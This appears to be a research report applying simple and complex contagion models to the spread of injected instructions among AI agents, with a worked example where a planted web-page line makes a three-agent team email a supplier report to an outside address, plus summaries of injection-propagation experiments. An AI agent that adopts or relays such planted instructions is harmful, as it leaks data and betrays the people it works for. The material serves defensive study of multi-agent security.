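# Simple and Complex Contagion in the Spread of Injected Instructions Among AI Agents

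## Injected instructions, contacts between agents, and two kinds of contagion

An injected instruction is a command that someone with no authority over an AI agent places in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The damage may stop with the first agent that acts on it, but agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's output, so the instruction can spread from one agent to the next. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a threat model for such groups, credits Lee and Tiwari with the first demonstration, in 2024, that malicious prompts can copy themselves between agents much as a computer virus does.

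Researchers who study how diseases, rumours and habits spread among people distinguish two patterns. In simple contagion, each contact has an independent chance of success. In complex contagion, adoption depends on several contacts reinforcing one another. If injected instructions spread by simple contagion, every contact is dangerous on its own, but if they spread by complex contagion, a defender can do a lot just by preventing repeated exposure.

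### Agents, context and memory

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM, or large language model, is a program that continues a text by predicting one small piece (a "token") at a time. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop works. The model starts from a text called its context and writes a continuation. When the continuation contains a request to use a tool (open a file, run a command, fetch a page), the surrounding software runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer text. The context contains all the information an agent has about its current job, apart from what the model learned in training.

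An agent's context has a size limit, and a new session usually starts with a fresh context. Developers therefore give agents storage that outlasts the session. Zhang and colleagues sort it into three forms: rule files with instructions for working on a given project, records the agent leaves (patches, intermediate results, tool outputs), and outside documentation. Some of this material loads automatically before the agent begins, while other material enters the context only when the agent opens a file or a search system identifies a fragment as relevant to the task.

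A stored instruction has not yet reached any agent. Zhang and colleagues delivered the same rules to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, under two different file names, one of which the agent does not load by default. Under that name, obedience to three of the nine test rules fell from four runs in four to none. Search-based memory also misses material. The strongest system they tested brought only 79% of the shared material into the first recall of every related task. These were ordinary rules and project records, but a planted instruction in the same store would have to be loaded or retrieved in the same way. A *contact*, or *exposure*, is one occasion on which an agent reads the injected instruction. The number of agents with access to a poisoned file can be much larger than the number of contacts.

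### Why a model can take text for a command

Programmers largely solved a version of this problem in databases. Attackers used to enter commands in SQL, the language databases accept, into form fields meant for names or addresses. Programmers now send the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models, because a model doesn't separate instructions from other text and only predicts the next token from a single stream. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. The model may comply, even though the line is part of the document it was supposed to assess. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt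 injection because the attacker never addresses the system directly.

Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. They wrap outside documents in delimiters, label each message with its sender's role, and train models to rank those roles, with the operator's system prompt at the top and tool results at the bottom. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and labels useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently data, a difficulty that better labels would not remove. A request in an email is data if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it is a task if the user has told the agent to deal with whatever the inbox requires.

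In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) a task with conflicting instructions from up to five sources: the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. In one trial, each source contained a different style for naming fields, and the model used the style from the tool result, which the usual ranking puts last. When the operator's instruction came first, the Qwen models usually followed conflicting later lines instead, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the operator. Among replies that followed one side, at most 2.92% mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, judging by keyword patterns. The conflicts were mostly over harmless matters of format and procedure, so these figures don't measure how often an attack succeeds. They do show that models can give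 little weight to where an instruction comes from, and that their replies rarely alert the reader to a conflict.

### One instruction, three agents

Suppose a company uses three agents to prepare a weekly report on its suppliers. The researcher reads web pages and saves notes, the editor turns the notes into the report, and the dispatcher emails it to management. Somebody has planted an instruction on one supplier's page for any automated reader to have the report sent to an outside address as well.

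The first contact occurs when the researcher opens the page and the page's text enters its context. The researcher may ignore the line, or it may treat the line as a requirement of the job and save it in the notes as one. An agent has *adopted* an injected instruction when it acts on the instruction or stores it as its own, so a researcher that saves the line has adopted it. It has also *relayed* the instruction, because the notes are for the editor to read.

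The editor now has its first contact with the line, which appears among real requirements in a colleague's working notes rather than on a stranger's web page. If the editor includes the line in the brief, the dispatcher reads it there and sends the report to the outsider. The dispatcher was the only agent that could send email, and it never saw the web page.

Two variations cause problems later. In the first, the researcher notes that the page contains an odd line and quotes it as a curiosity. The researcher hasn't adopted the instruction, but the editor still has a contact. In the second, the dispatcher reads both the notes and the brief. The dispatcher then has two contacts, which look like two colleagues agreeing, although both texts come from the same web page.

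Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tested a two-agent version of this chain. One agent read a poisoned page and wrote a summary to shared memory; another read the memory and could send a report. Each planted instruction carried a unique code, and Wang logged how far the code travelled. Every model was exposed to the instruction in every attacked run, but how far the code travelled depended almost entirely on the model. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, the code reached the outgoing report in eight of eight runs. With GPT-5-mini, it did in three of twenty. With two Claude models, it never reached shared memory in forty runs. Whenever the first agent wrote the code to memory, the second acted on it, so in this set-up the models differed only in whether the code got into the summary. The samples are small and the attacks were undisguised. Because the code tracks copying, its presence in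 shared memory also doesn't show whether the first agent adopted the instruction or only quoted it.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Mind Viruses*, a study of beliefs and goals that spread through teams of agents. They put six agents on a coding project and seeded one of them, through its system prompt, with a cause to promote. At the end of the run, a judging model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, meaning that the file clearly advocated the cause, counted as infection. In one layout, the seeded agent could message everyone. In another, it could message only one teammate, who had to pass the idea on to the rest. Infection rates were low in the second layout because the idea often failed at the second hop. An agent persuaded by a message will not necessarily persuade others.

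### Three ways of passing text

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes these systems as autonomous agents that have delegated authority over tools, share persistent memory and coordinate by communicating. Their communication channel determines which agents encounter an instruction, and how often.

Direct messages are the easiest contacts to picture. In *AgentsNet* (2025), a benchmark for coordination, each agent knows the names of its neighbours. In every round it reads their latest messages and writes a new one to each. The sender and recipient are identifiable, so an observer can count contacts by counting messages. Hand-overs are similar, except that the output of one agent, often reworded or summarised, becomes part of the next agent's prompt. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common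 where agents work in sequence.

With a shared memory or file, one agent leaves text in a common place, addressed to no one, and others read it when they have reason to. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move in this direction, away from early systems in which each agent kept its own memory and exchanged messages, partly because the messaging was redundant and used a lot of resources. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) goes further, with a system in which agents have no private memory or direct contact and communicate only through a single public board. A line planted on such a board is a *common source*, a single text that many agents read or that one agent reads many times.

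A message queue is a waiting list run by software. Agents or people add items, and the software hands them to agents that are ready for work. The coding team in the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues used a queue for its subtasks, alongside direct messages and shared files. Whoever adds an item often cannot tell which agent will read it. Depending on the delivery rules, an item may go to one agent, to several, or to the same agent twice.

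Agents need these channels to cooperate, so none of them is a flaw. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* lists three requirements for spread between agents: message passing, shared assumptions of trust, and no check on content as it passes from one agent to the next. A working team has message passing by design and usually much of the trust.

### Simple and complex contagion

In simple contagion, one source is enough, though a single contact may fail. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007), which set out the contrast between simple and complex contagion, gives the example of a football result. Someone who hears the score from one friend can pass it on without asking anyone else. A cold shows how a single contact can fail. Someone who shares a flat with a sick person may escape infection on Monday and catch the cold on Thursday. The total risk grows with each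 day, even if each day is no more dangerous than the last. The independent cascade model puts this idea into network form by giving each new adopter one independent chance to convert each neighbour.

The fax machine spread differently. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2017), in *Complex Contagions*, note that a fax machine is worthless when only one person has one. A single owner gives an acquaintance little reason to buy one, however often the owner recommends it. The acquaintance has more reason to buy once several contacts own one, because there are then more people to fax. Threshold models describe this kind of spread by having a person adopt once a set number or share of neighbours has done so.

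Centola and Macy classify the fax case as complex because of the number of *sources* a person needs, regardless of the number of exposures. Ten reminders from one friend are ten exposures but only one source. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) instead uses the probability of adoption per exposure. If that probability stays the same as more neighbours exert influence, the contagion is simple; if it rises or falls, the contagion is complex. This definition also counts a rumour as complex if it grows stale as more people repeat it. It is clearer to call the stale rumour a case of *saturation*, where further contacts are less effective than the first, and to reserve *complex contagion* for *reinforcement*, where contacts make one another more effective.

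Both definitions assume that the sources are other people and can be counted. An agent that opens the same poisoned file three times has had three contacts with one source. If its chance of adoption rose with each reading, that would be reinforcement, but nothing like the fax machine example. The agent would also need some trace of the earlier readings in its context or stored memory, because otherwise the model would process each reading as if it were the first.

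### Three questions inside one

The claim that repeated exposure dominates the spread of injected instructions can mean at least three things, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

The claim that repetition matters can mean that most adoptions happen after the first contact. If 1,000 agents each meet an instruction three times, and each contact converts one in five of those that have not yet adopted it, the first contact converts 200 agents, the second 160 and the third 128. Of these 488 adoptions, 288 (59%) come after the first contact. The *cumulative adoption curve*, the share of agents that have adopted after a given number of contacts, climbs from 20% to 36% to just under 49%. Repeated contact produces most of the adoptions in this example, but there is no reinforcement, because earlier contacts do not make an agent more likely to adopt at the next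 one.

Whether a later contact is more effective than the first is a separate question. It requires comparing the *first-contact probability* with the *repeat-contact probability*, the chance that an agent that has not yet adopted will do so at a later contact. In the example, both are 20%. If the first contact instead converts 600 of the 1,000 agents and the second converts 320 of the remaining 400, the later contact is more effective (80% against 60%), even though nearly two thirds of all adoptions happen at the first. An analyst who looked only at timing would wrongly conclude that later contacts are more effective in the original example, and would miss that they are in the变 second.

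An outbreak may need several adopters before it can grow. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which every newcomer must meet two infected contacts, so a single infected individual can never start an outbreak. Spread of that kind has a *critical mass*, a share of initial adopters below which it dies out. But reinforcement does not always create a critical mass. If a first contact sometimes succeeds by itself and later ones succeed more often, one adopter may be enough to start an outbreak. Simple contagion from one adopter can also die out by chance, with no critical mass involved.

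In the coding team studied by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a single seeded agent was enough to infect others, so the spread did not need several initial adopters. But that agent could write to the same teammates repeatedly over its 30 turns, and the final count of infected agents does not show how many messages each conversion took or whether the fifth message worked better than the first. The rest of this report therefore treats timing, reinforcement and critical mass as separate questions.

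## How independent contacts add up without reinforcement

The standard model of simple contagion is the independent cascade, which comes from research on marketing. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) used it to study who should get a company's few free samples so that word of mouth produces the most buyers. The model can also describe agents that pass an injected instruction to one another.

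### One try per neighbour

The model needs a network of links, which show who can influence whom, and a probability for each link. It then runs in rounds:

1. A few members have adopted at the start.
2. Each member that has just adopted gets a single chance to convert each neighbour that has not. The attempt succeeds with the link's probability, however many others have already tried.
3. Newly converted members make their own attempts in the next round. A member whose attempt failed never tries that neighbour again.
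4. The spread ends when a round produces no new adopters. Nobody gives up what they have adopted.

Kempe and colleagues point out that, because each link carries at most one attempt, flipping the coins for all the links before the process begins doesn't change the odds of any outcome. A link is "live" if its coin flip succeeds. A member adopts exactly when a chain of live links connects it to one of the starting adopters. In the team that prepares the supplier report, suppose the researcher has adopted the planted instruction and every link has a 50% chance. The dispatcher reads both the researcher's notes and the editor's brief. It adopts if its link to the researcher is live (50%) or if both links on the route through the editor are live (25%). The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.75, or 62.5%.

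The earlier marketing research that Kempe and colleagues credit for the model did not always limit each contact to one try. *Using Complex Systems Analysis to Advance Marketing Theory Development* (Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, 2001) simulated a market of 1,000 potential buyers in which every past buyer had a new chance of persuading every non-buyer in each period. With 500 past buyers and a chance of 0.0005 per pair, a non-buyer had a 22% chance of buying in one period, and the same 500 people would try again in the next.

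Teams of agents can resemble this market more than the standard cascade. In the coding team that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, the seeded agent could message the same teammates over 30 turns, but the standard model allows it only one attempt on each teammate. Kempe and colleagues had a similar problem when testing their methods on a network of physicists, many of whom had written several papers together. They treated each joint paper as a separate link with its own chance p, so a physicist who had written c papers with a co-author had a total chance of 1 − (1 − p)^c of converting them. At 10% per paper, five joint papers give 41%. The same method can cover repeated messages from one sender if each message has an independent chance of success. However, it combines all the messages into one attempt, so it doesn't show which of them worked.

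### Small chances, many times over

The co-author formula is also the cumulative adoption curve for independent contacts. An agent that has had k contacts, each with chance p, remains unconverted only if all k failed. One contact fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and k in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of agents that have adopted after k contacts is therefore

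1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each contact with an injected instruction has an independent 5% chance of converting an agent, and each agent has 20 contacts. All 20 contacts fail for 0.95^20 of the agents, or about 36%, so about 64% adopt the instruction. The first contact converts only 5% of the agents, so about 92% of the adoptions come from later contacts, even though every contact is equally effective.

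In the earlier example of three contacts at 20% each, 59% of adoptions came after the first contact. That share mostly reflects how weak the first contact is and how many others follow. With 20 contacts at 50% each, half of the adopters would adopt at the first. Limiting repeat contacts helps a defender even when contagion is simple. If each agent met the instruction with a 5% chance of adoption per contact five times instead of 20, about 23% would adopt instead of 64%.

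Small chances add up across a network too. An adopter with 20 neighbours and a 5% chance of converting each will convert one of them on average. Pei and Makse (2013), in *Spreading dynamics in complex networks*, put the boundary for large outbreaks at this point in a randomly mixed population where each infected person is infectious for a single step. An outbreak can reach a substantial share of a large population if the chance per contact is above one divided by the average number of neighbours, but reaches only a negligible share if it is below. This boundary is a level of the chance per contact, whereas a critical mass is a number of initial adopters.

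### Chances that change from one contact to the next

The chance need not stay at 5%. Let f(m) be the chance that an agent adopts at its m-th contact, given that it has not adopted so far. Then f(1) is the first-contact probability, and f(2), f(3) and so on are the repeat-contact probabilities. An agent holds out through m contacts only if each one fails in turn, so the cumulative adoption curve becomes

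F(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m))

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) uses this formula to predict how posts spread among AI agents, and shows that F never falls, whatever the shape of f. If a tenth contact has no effect, the cumulative curve is flat at that point, because earlier adoptions still count. A rising cumulative curve is therefore not evidence of reinforcement.

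The formula holds for any agent, as a matter of arithmetic, because it includes the condition "given that it has not adopted so far." Without that condition, it becomes a prediction that can fail. For example, an experimenter might measure each f(m) on fresh agents, showing some of them one copy of an instruction and others three, and then multiply the results. That works only if earlier refusals do not affect later decisions. Baumann and Starnini note that memory makes an agent's successive decisions depend on one another, so the single-decision measurements no longer give the cumulative curve.

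The same process can also be described with one random draw per agent. Before any contact, each agent draws a hidden threshold, which is the number of contacts at which it will adopt. The probability of drawing a threshold of m or lower is F(m). In the 5% example, about 50 agents in 1,000 draw a threshold of 1, about 48 draw a threshold of 2, and about 358 draw one above 20. Nothing is random after the draw, and each agent adopts when its count of contacts reaches its threshold.

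To see that the two descriptions match, consider the agents that have not adopted after m − 1 contacts. Their thresholds must all be m or higher. The fraction of them whose threshold is exactly m, and who therefore adopt at the next contact, is

(F(m) − F(m − 1)) / (1 − F(m − 1))

This equals f(m), the chance in the original description. If an agent adopts at its seventh contact, the record is the same whether it needed seven contacts or faced the same small risk seven times and escaped the first six.

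### Cascades and thresholds as one model

Numbering the contacts treats all sources alike, but a colleague's notes may be more persuasive than a stranger's web page. Kempe and colleagues allow for this with two broader models. In the general cascade model, a source's chance of success can depend on which other sources have already tried and failed. In the general threshold model, each agent draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and adopts once the combined influence of the neighbours that have already adopted reaches that threshold.

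Pei and Makse divide models of spreading into those where each interaction has an independent chance of transmission and threshold models, where the effect of one contact depends on the others. Kempe and colleagues gave formulas that convert any general threshold model into an equivalent general cascade model and vice versa, and *Influential Nodes in a Diffusion Model for Social Networks* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2005) supplied the proof.

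A threshold model can reproduce the effect of two contacts that do not influence each other. Suppose the researcher's notes alone would convert the dispatcher 20% of the time and the editor's brief alone 40% of the time. If the two contacts are independent, together they convert it 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52% of the time. In the threshold version, the dispatcher draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The notes convert it if the threshold is at most 0.2, and the notes and brief together convert it if the threshold is at most 0.52. If the notes fail, the threshold must be above 0.2, and the brief then succeeds if the threshold is at most 0.52. The chance of that is 0.32 / 0.8 = 40%, the same as for the brief alone.

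The kind of contagion depends on the two texts' combined chance of converting the dispatcher. If that chance is 60%, the brief's chance after the notes have failed is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 50%. This is higher than the brief's 40% alone, so there is reinforcement. If the combined chance is 50%, the brief's chance after the notes have failed is only 37.5%, which is saturation. Pei and Makse's contrast fits the common threshold models but not thresholds in general.

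The widely used linear threshold model predicts the total of 60% because it adds the influences of different neighbours, here 20% and 40%. Adding them this way assumes reinforcement. When two contacts are independent, some agents would have adopted after either one, so the second contact adds nothing for them. The total can reach the full sum only if the second contact succeeds more often with agents that resisted the first than it would have on its own.

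The equivalence requires only that the order of the contacts not affect the total. Together, the notes and the brief must convert the dispatcher equally often whichever it reads first. Language models may not meet this condition. In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, the Qwen models usually followed conflicting lines that came after the operator's instruction, which suggests that position can matter. Where it does, an analyst can still calculate f(m) for contacts in the order they occurred, but cannot assume the same figures hold for another order.

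### Saturation as a decreasing cascade

The decreasing cascade model, which Kempe and colleagues define in their 2005 paper, adds one restriction to the general cascade. A source's chance of success may stay the same or fall as more sources try and fail, but it may never rise. In symbols, if S is a set of sources that have already tried and T is a larger set containing all of S, then a further source u must satisfy

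p(u, S) ≥ p(u, T)

where p(u, S) is the chance that u succeeds after everyone in S has failed. They describe a person who has resisted many attempts as more "marketing-saturated". The independent cascade is the limiting case, in which the chance never changes. At the other extreme is a model from their 2003 paper called "Only-Listen-Once", where the first neighbour to try has some chance of success and everyone after that fails. With a first chance of 5%, adoption would stay at 5% even after 20 contacts.

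The cumulative curve flattens even when contacts are independent, so flattening alone does not show that contacts are becoming less effective. In the 5% example with 1,000 agents, the first contact converts 50 agents, the tenth about 32 and the twentieth about 19. Each contact still converts 5% of the remaining agents, but fewer remain each time. Kempe and colleagues separate the two effects mathematically. Under ordinary diminishing returns, each new source adds less to the total. The decreasing cascade condition is stricter because it first divides what each source adds by the share of agents not yet converted.

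### Testing for reinforcement

A test for reinforcement needs the same division. The extended independent cascade model in Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan (2022), *A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks*, shows why. In this model, an agent's chance of resisting shrinks by a fixed fraction, α, with each further contact. The contacts are independent if α is zero and reinforce one another if it is positive. The table below compares a version with α = 0.02 to three other processes. All four start with a 5% chance of infection at the first contact.

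| Process | Chance at 2nd contact, if not yet adopted | Chance at 10th contact, if not yet adopted | Adopted after 5 contacts | Adopted after 20 contacts | Share of adoptions after the first contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation: later contacts half as effective | 2.5% | 2.5% | 14% | 41% | 88% |
| Independent contacts | 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| Linear threshold: each contact adds 5 points | 5.3% | 9.1% | 25% | 100% | 95% |
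| Reinforcement in the model of Keating and colleagues | 6.9% | 21% | 37% | 99% | 95% |

The last column is almost useless for telling the processes apart, because even when every later contact is only half as effective as the first, 88% of the adoptions come after the first contact. In the linear threshold row, the chance that a remaining agent adopts rises with each contact. This row is the easiest to misread because its cumulative curve is a straight line, which looks like a constant effect. Fifty agents adopt at every contact, which is 5% of the 1,000 agents at the first contact but 10% of the 500 left at the eleventh. After five contacts, total adoption is only about two percentage points higher than with independent contacts, so an experiment that stops early could easily miss the difference.

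The repeat-contact probability is therefore the figure to compare. For each contact number, it is the number of agents that adopt at that contact divided by the number that had the contact and had not adopted before it. The calculation for the second contact excludes agents that never had one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 agents adopt at the first contact, only 400 of the other 950 encounter the instruction again, and 20 of those 400 adopt. The repeat-contact probability is 20 out of 400, or 5%, the same as at the first contact. Dividing by all 950 would give 2.1% and wrongly suggest saturation.

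If the agents are alike, a constant figure indicates simple contagion, a rising one indicates reinforcement, and a falling one indicates saturation. If some agents are easier to persuade, they tend to adopt first, so the remaining agents are more resistant. This lowers the later figures and can hide reinforcement.

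## When several contacts do more than separate ones would

If reinforcement is strong enough, an instruction that dies out when one agent carries it may spread widely through the group when twenty do. Sociologists used threshold models to explain how this can happen.

### Thresholds in a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) examined why similar crowds can behave so differently. He gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. A would-be rioter's risk of arrest falls as more people join in, and the threshold is the point where the benefits of rioting begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

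His example is a square with 100 people whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, then the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, the riot ends with one broken window, because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a crowd does. Similarly, an outbreak among agents that stops after one adopter doesn't show that the other agents were hard to convert.

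The process follows a short formula. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the spread stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter used this to show how suddenly the outcome can change. With thresholds spread around an average of 25 in a bell curve, widening the curve at first raises the final number of rioters only gradually, to about six. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100.

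Much of this fragility comes from assuming that everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd. Language models often respond differently to the same text on different runs, so one missing threshold is less likely to stop an outbreak among agents than it is to stop Granovetter's riot.

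### Thresholds on a network

Duncan Watts's 2002 model puts the thresholds on a network, where each member sees only its neighbours, rather than everyone as in the square, and adopts once a set fraction of those neighbours have. According to *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Watts sorted members into innovators (who adopt unprompted), vulnerable members (who need one adopting neighbour) and stable members (who need more than one).

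An agent's number of neighbours matters as much as its threshold. An agent that adopts when 20% of its neighbours have done so is vulnerable to a single adopter if it has five neighbours. With ten neighbours it is stable, because it would need two. Spread can therefore be easier when agents see less of the population, since one adopter is a larger share of a small neighbourhood. A single adopter can start a large cascade if enough vulnerable agents are connected to one another, and among those agents the spread is effectively simple contagion.

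### Long ties and wide bridges

A long tie connects two members who would otherwise be far apart in the network, such as a villager and a cousin in the city. A few long ties can greatly speed up the spread of a disease or news. Centola and Macy argued that these ties can fail to carry a complex contagion because each usually supplies only one source.

Centola and Macy first analysed contagion on a ring in which each member has four neighbours, the two nearest on each side. If members need only one adopting neighbour, a single tie across the ring starts a second outbreak on the far side. If they need two, a single tie cannot start one, but three ties can. Two ties convert the first member on the far side, and the third combines with this new adopter to convert a member nearby. The pair can then convert others around the ring. Centola and Macy call the number of ties between two neighbourhoods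 the width of the bridge. When members need *a* adopting neighbours, the bridge must contain *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, which is 1, 3, 6 and 10 for *a* from 1 to 4.

They then simulated a grid of 40,000 members with eight neighbours each and replaced local ties with random ones. When one adopting neighbour was enough, more random ties meant faster spread. When members needed two, a moderate number of random ties helped, but further rewiring slowed the spread by breaking up the local bridges. The contagion failed once about 10% of the ties were random, or about 3% when members needed three adopting neighbours. Every run reached either at least 99% of the members or fewer than 1%.

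Centola and Macy give several reasons why people might need more than one source. Some behaviours are worth more when others take part, some seem less deviant once friends have adopted them, and excitement can build in a gathering. Credibility is the reason that applies most easily to injected instructions. A surprising story seems less likely to be one person's invention when several people tell it, and an agent might likewise give more weight to an odd requirement that appears in two colleagues' notes.

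### Messages, sources and fractions

"Several contacts" can mean several messages from one source, messages from several sources, or adoption by a certain fraction of an agent's neighbours. Centola and Macy count distinct sources, so repeated contact with one carrier is still simple contagion by their definition.

A threshold set as a fraction of neighbours also depends on how many have *not* adopted. In Centola and Macy's example, whether someone refrains from littering may depend on how many neighbours refrain compared with how many litter. An urban legend, by contrast, may need only a certain number of tellers, no matter how many people never mention it. Centola and Macy also point out that one adopter among eight neighbours and six among 48 are the same fraction, but a contagion with the first threshold is simple and one with the second is complex.

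The table shows what an agent would do in three situations under three different rules.

| Situation | Rule: two messages | Rule: two sources | Rule: a quarter of colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 8 colleagues has adopted and sends three messages | Adopts | Does not adopt | Does not adopt (12.5%) |
| Three of 8 colleagues have adopted and send one message each | Adopts | Adopts | Adopts (37.5%) |
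| Three of 48 colleagues have adopted and send one message each | Adopts | Adopts | Does not adopt (6.25%) |

An experiment that used only the middle situation could not distinguish the rules, which call for different defences. Deleting repeat messages from the same sender would help in the first situation if two messages are enough, but would make no difference under the other two rules. Adding uninvolved colleagues protects an agent only if it responds to fractions. Even then, the agent needs some way of knowing what those colleagues think, which it lacks if it hears only from adopters.

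### Doses and memory

Simple contagion and thresholds are two ends of a range. Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, built a single model that covers both ends and the cases between them. It works like this:

1. At each step, every agent meets one other agent, chosen at random.
2. If the other agent has adopted, a "dose" of influence gets through with probability p. Doses may vary in size.
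3. Each agent adds up the doses from its last T meetings. Older doses drop out of the total.
4. An agent adopts when its total reaches its threshold. Thresholds may differ from agent to agent, but each agent's threshold stays fixed.
5. Once an adopter's total falls below its threshold, it may recover, and a recovered agent may become open to infection again.

For injected instructions, a dose corresponds to a contact in which the agent reads the instruction, and p is the probability that a meeting delivers a dose, since the instruction doesn't come up in every meeting. If one dose is always enough, the model gives simple contagion, in which each meeting passes on the instruction with probability p. If every meeting delivers a dose and each agent needs five, it gives a threshold model.

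The sizes of the doses and the spread of the thresholds matter only through the numbers P1, P2, P3 and so on, where Pk is the chance that k doses within the memory window convert an agent. In the version that Dodds and Watts solved exactly, adopters recover as soon as their total drops below their threshold and can be infected again at once. If φ is the share of agents that have adopted, each meeting delivers a dose with probability pφ. The share is steady when

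φ = Σ C(T, k) × (pφ)^k × (1 − pφ)^(T − k) × Pk, summed over k from 1 to T

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k meetings out of T. The right-hand side goes through every number of doses an agent might have in memory, and multiplies the chance of having that many by the chance that they convert it.

Dodds (2017), in *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion*, gives a simple explanation of when a very small outbreak grows. A newly infected agent stays infected for T steps, until the dose that converted it drops out of memory. In that time it meets T others and passes on pT doses on average. Adopters are still so rare that hardly anyone receives two doses, so each dose succeeds with probability P1. The outbreak grows if

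p × T × P1 > 1

or, put another way, if p is above the critical value 1/(T × P1). P2 becomes important once there are enough adopters for some agents to receive two doses.

### Three classes of outbreak

Dodds and Watts found that T, P1 and P2 are enough to sort the model's behaviour into three classes. The conditions below come from the fuller table in Dodds and Watts (2005), in *A Generalized Model of Social and Biological Contagion*. (A sentence in that paper's text prints one of the inequalities the wrong way round.)

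| Class | Conditions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic threshold | P1 > P2/2 and P1 > 1/T | A tiny outbreak grows if p is above the critical value. The final share of adopters rises gradually from zero as p passes that value. |
| Vanishing critical mass | P1 < P2/2 and P1 > 1/T | Above the critical value, a tiny outbreak grows, and suddenly becomes large. Just below it, spread needs a critical mass, which shrinks to zero as p approaches the critical value. |
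| Pure critical mass | P1 < P2/2 and P1 < 1/T | A tiny outbreak dies out at every value of p. Spread needs a critical mass, if it can last at all. |

A critical mass can be a very sharp cutoff. In one of their examples from the middle class, with T = 10 and p = 0.445, an outbreak that starts with 17.4% of the population dies out, while one that starts with 17.5% lasts and eventually infects 90%.

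Independent contacts can never produce either of the critical-mass classes. If two doses act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P2 = 1 − (1 − P1)^2 = 2P1 − P1^2

Half of this is P1 − P1^2/2, which is always less than P1. For example, if P1 is 5%, P2 is 9.75% and half of it is 4.875%. Simple contagion therefore belongs to the ordinary epidemic class when P1 is above 1/T. If P1 is lower, the contagion dies out no matter how many agents carry it at the start.

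However, reinforcement does not guarantee a critical mass. P2 is cumulative, so the chance that the second contact succeeds after the first has failed is (P2 − P1)/(1 − P1). For P2 to be more than twice P1, this repeat-contact probability must be above P1/(1 − P1). When P1 is 5%, the cutoff is 5.3%, and the linear threshold process in the previous section is exactly at the cutoff. When P1 is 40%, the cutoff is 67%. An agent that adopts 40% of the time at the first contact and, if the first fails, 60% of the time at the second shows clear reinforcement, but a population of such agents still belongs to the epidemic class if T is at least 3. If P1 is at least 50%, P2 can't be more than twice P1, because it can't exceed 100%.

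The three classes describe how small outbreaks behave, but populations with very mixed thresholds can have further tipping points. Dodds and Watts give an example with T = 20 in which 15% of the population need one dose and 85% need six. A small outbreak can establish itself in this population, but many more people become infected beyond a second tipping point.

### How longer memory removes a critical mass

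Suppose one dose converts 5% of agents (P1) and two doses convert 30% (P2). About 26% of the agents that resist the first dose then adopt at the second, so reinforcement is strong. P1 is well below 15%, which is half of P2, so this case is not in the epidemic class. Memory determines which of the other two classes applies.

With T = 10, P1 (5%) is below 1/T (10%), so this is a case of pure critical mass. Even if every dose gets through, an early adopter passes on ten doses and converts an average of 0.5 agents. The critical value of p would be 1/(10 × 0.05) = 2, but a probability can't exceed 1.

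With T = 30, 1/T is 3.3%, which is now below P1. An early adopter can pass on 30 doses and convert 1.5 agents on average, so one adopter may be enough to start an outbreak. The critical value of p is 1/(30 × 0.05), or about 0.67. The class changes at T = 20, even though P1 and P2 stay the same.

The size of the critical mass also depends on what happens after three or more doses. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of agents need one dose, 25% need two, and the remaining 70% never adopt. If every dose gets through, solving the steady-state equation gives these results:

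- With T = 10, the instruction dies out unless about 11% of agents carry it. Above that level, it settles at about 20%.
- With T = 30, an outbreak of any size can grow, and it settles at about 30%, which is almost everyone who can be converted.
- With T = 30 but only half the doses getting through, a critical mass returns, at about 1.3% of agents.

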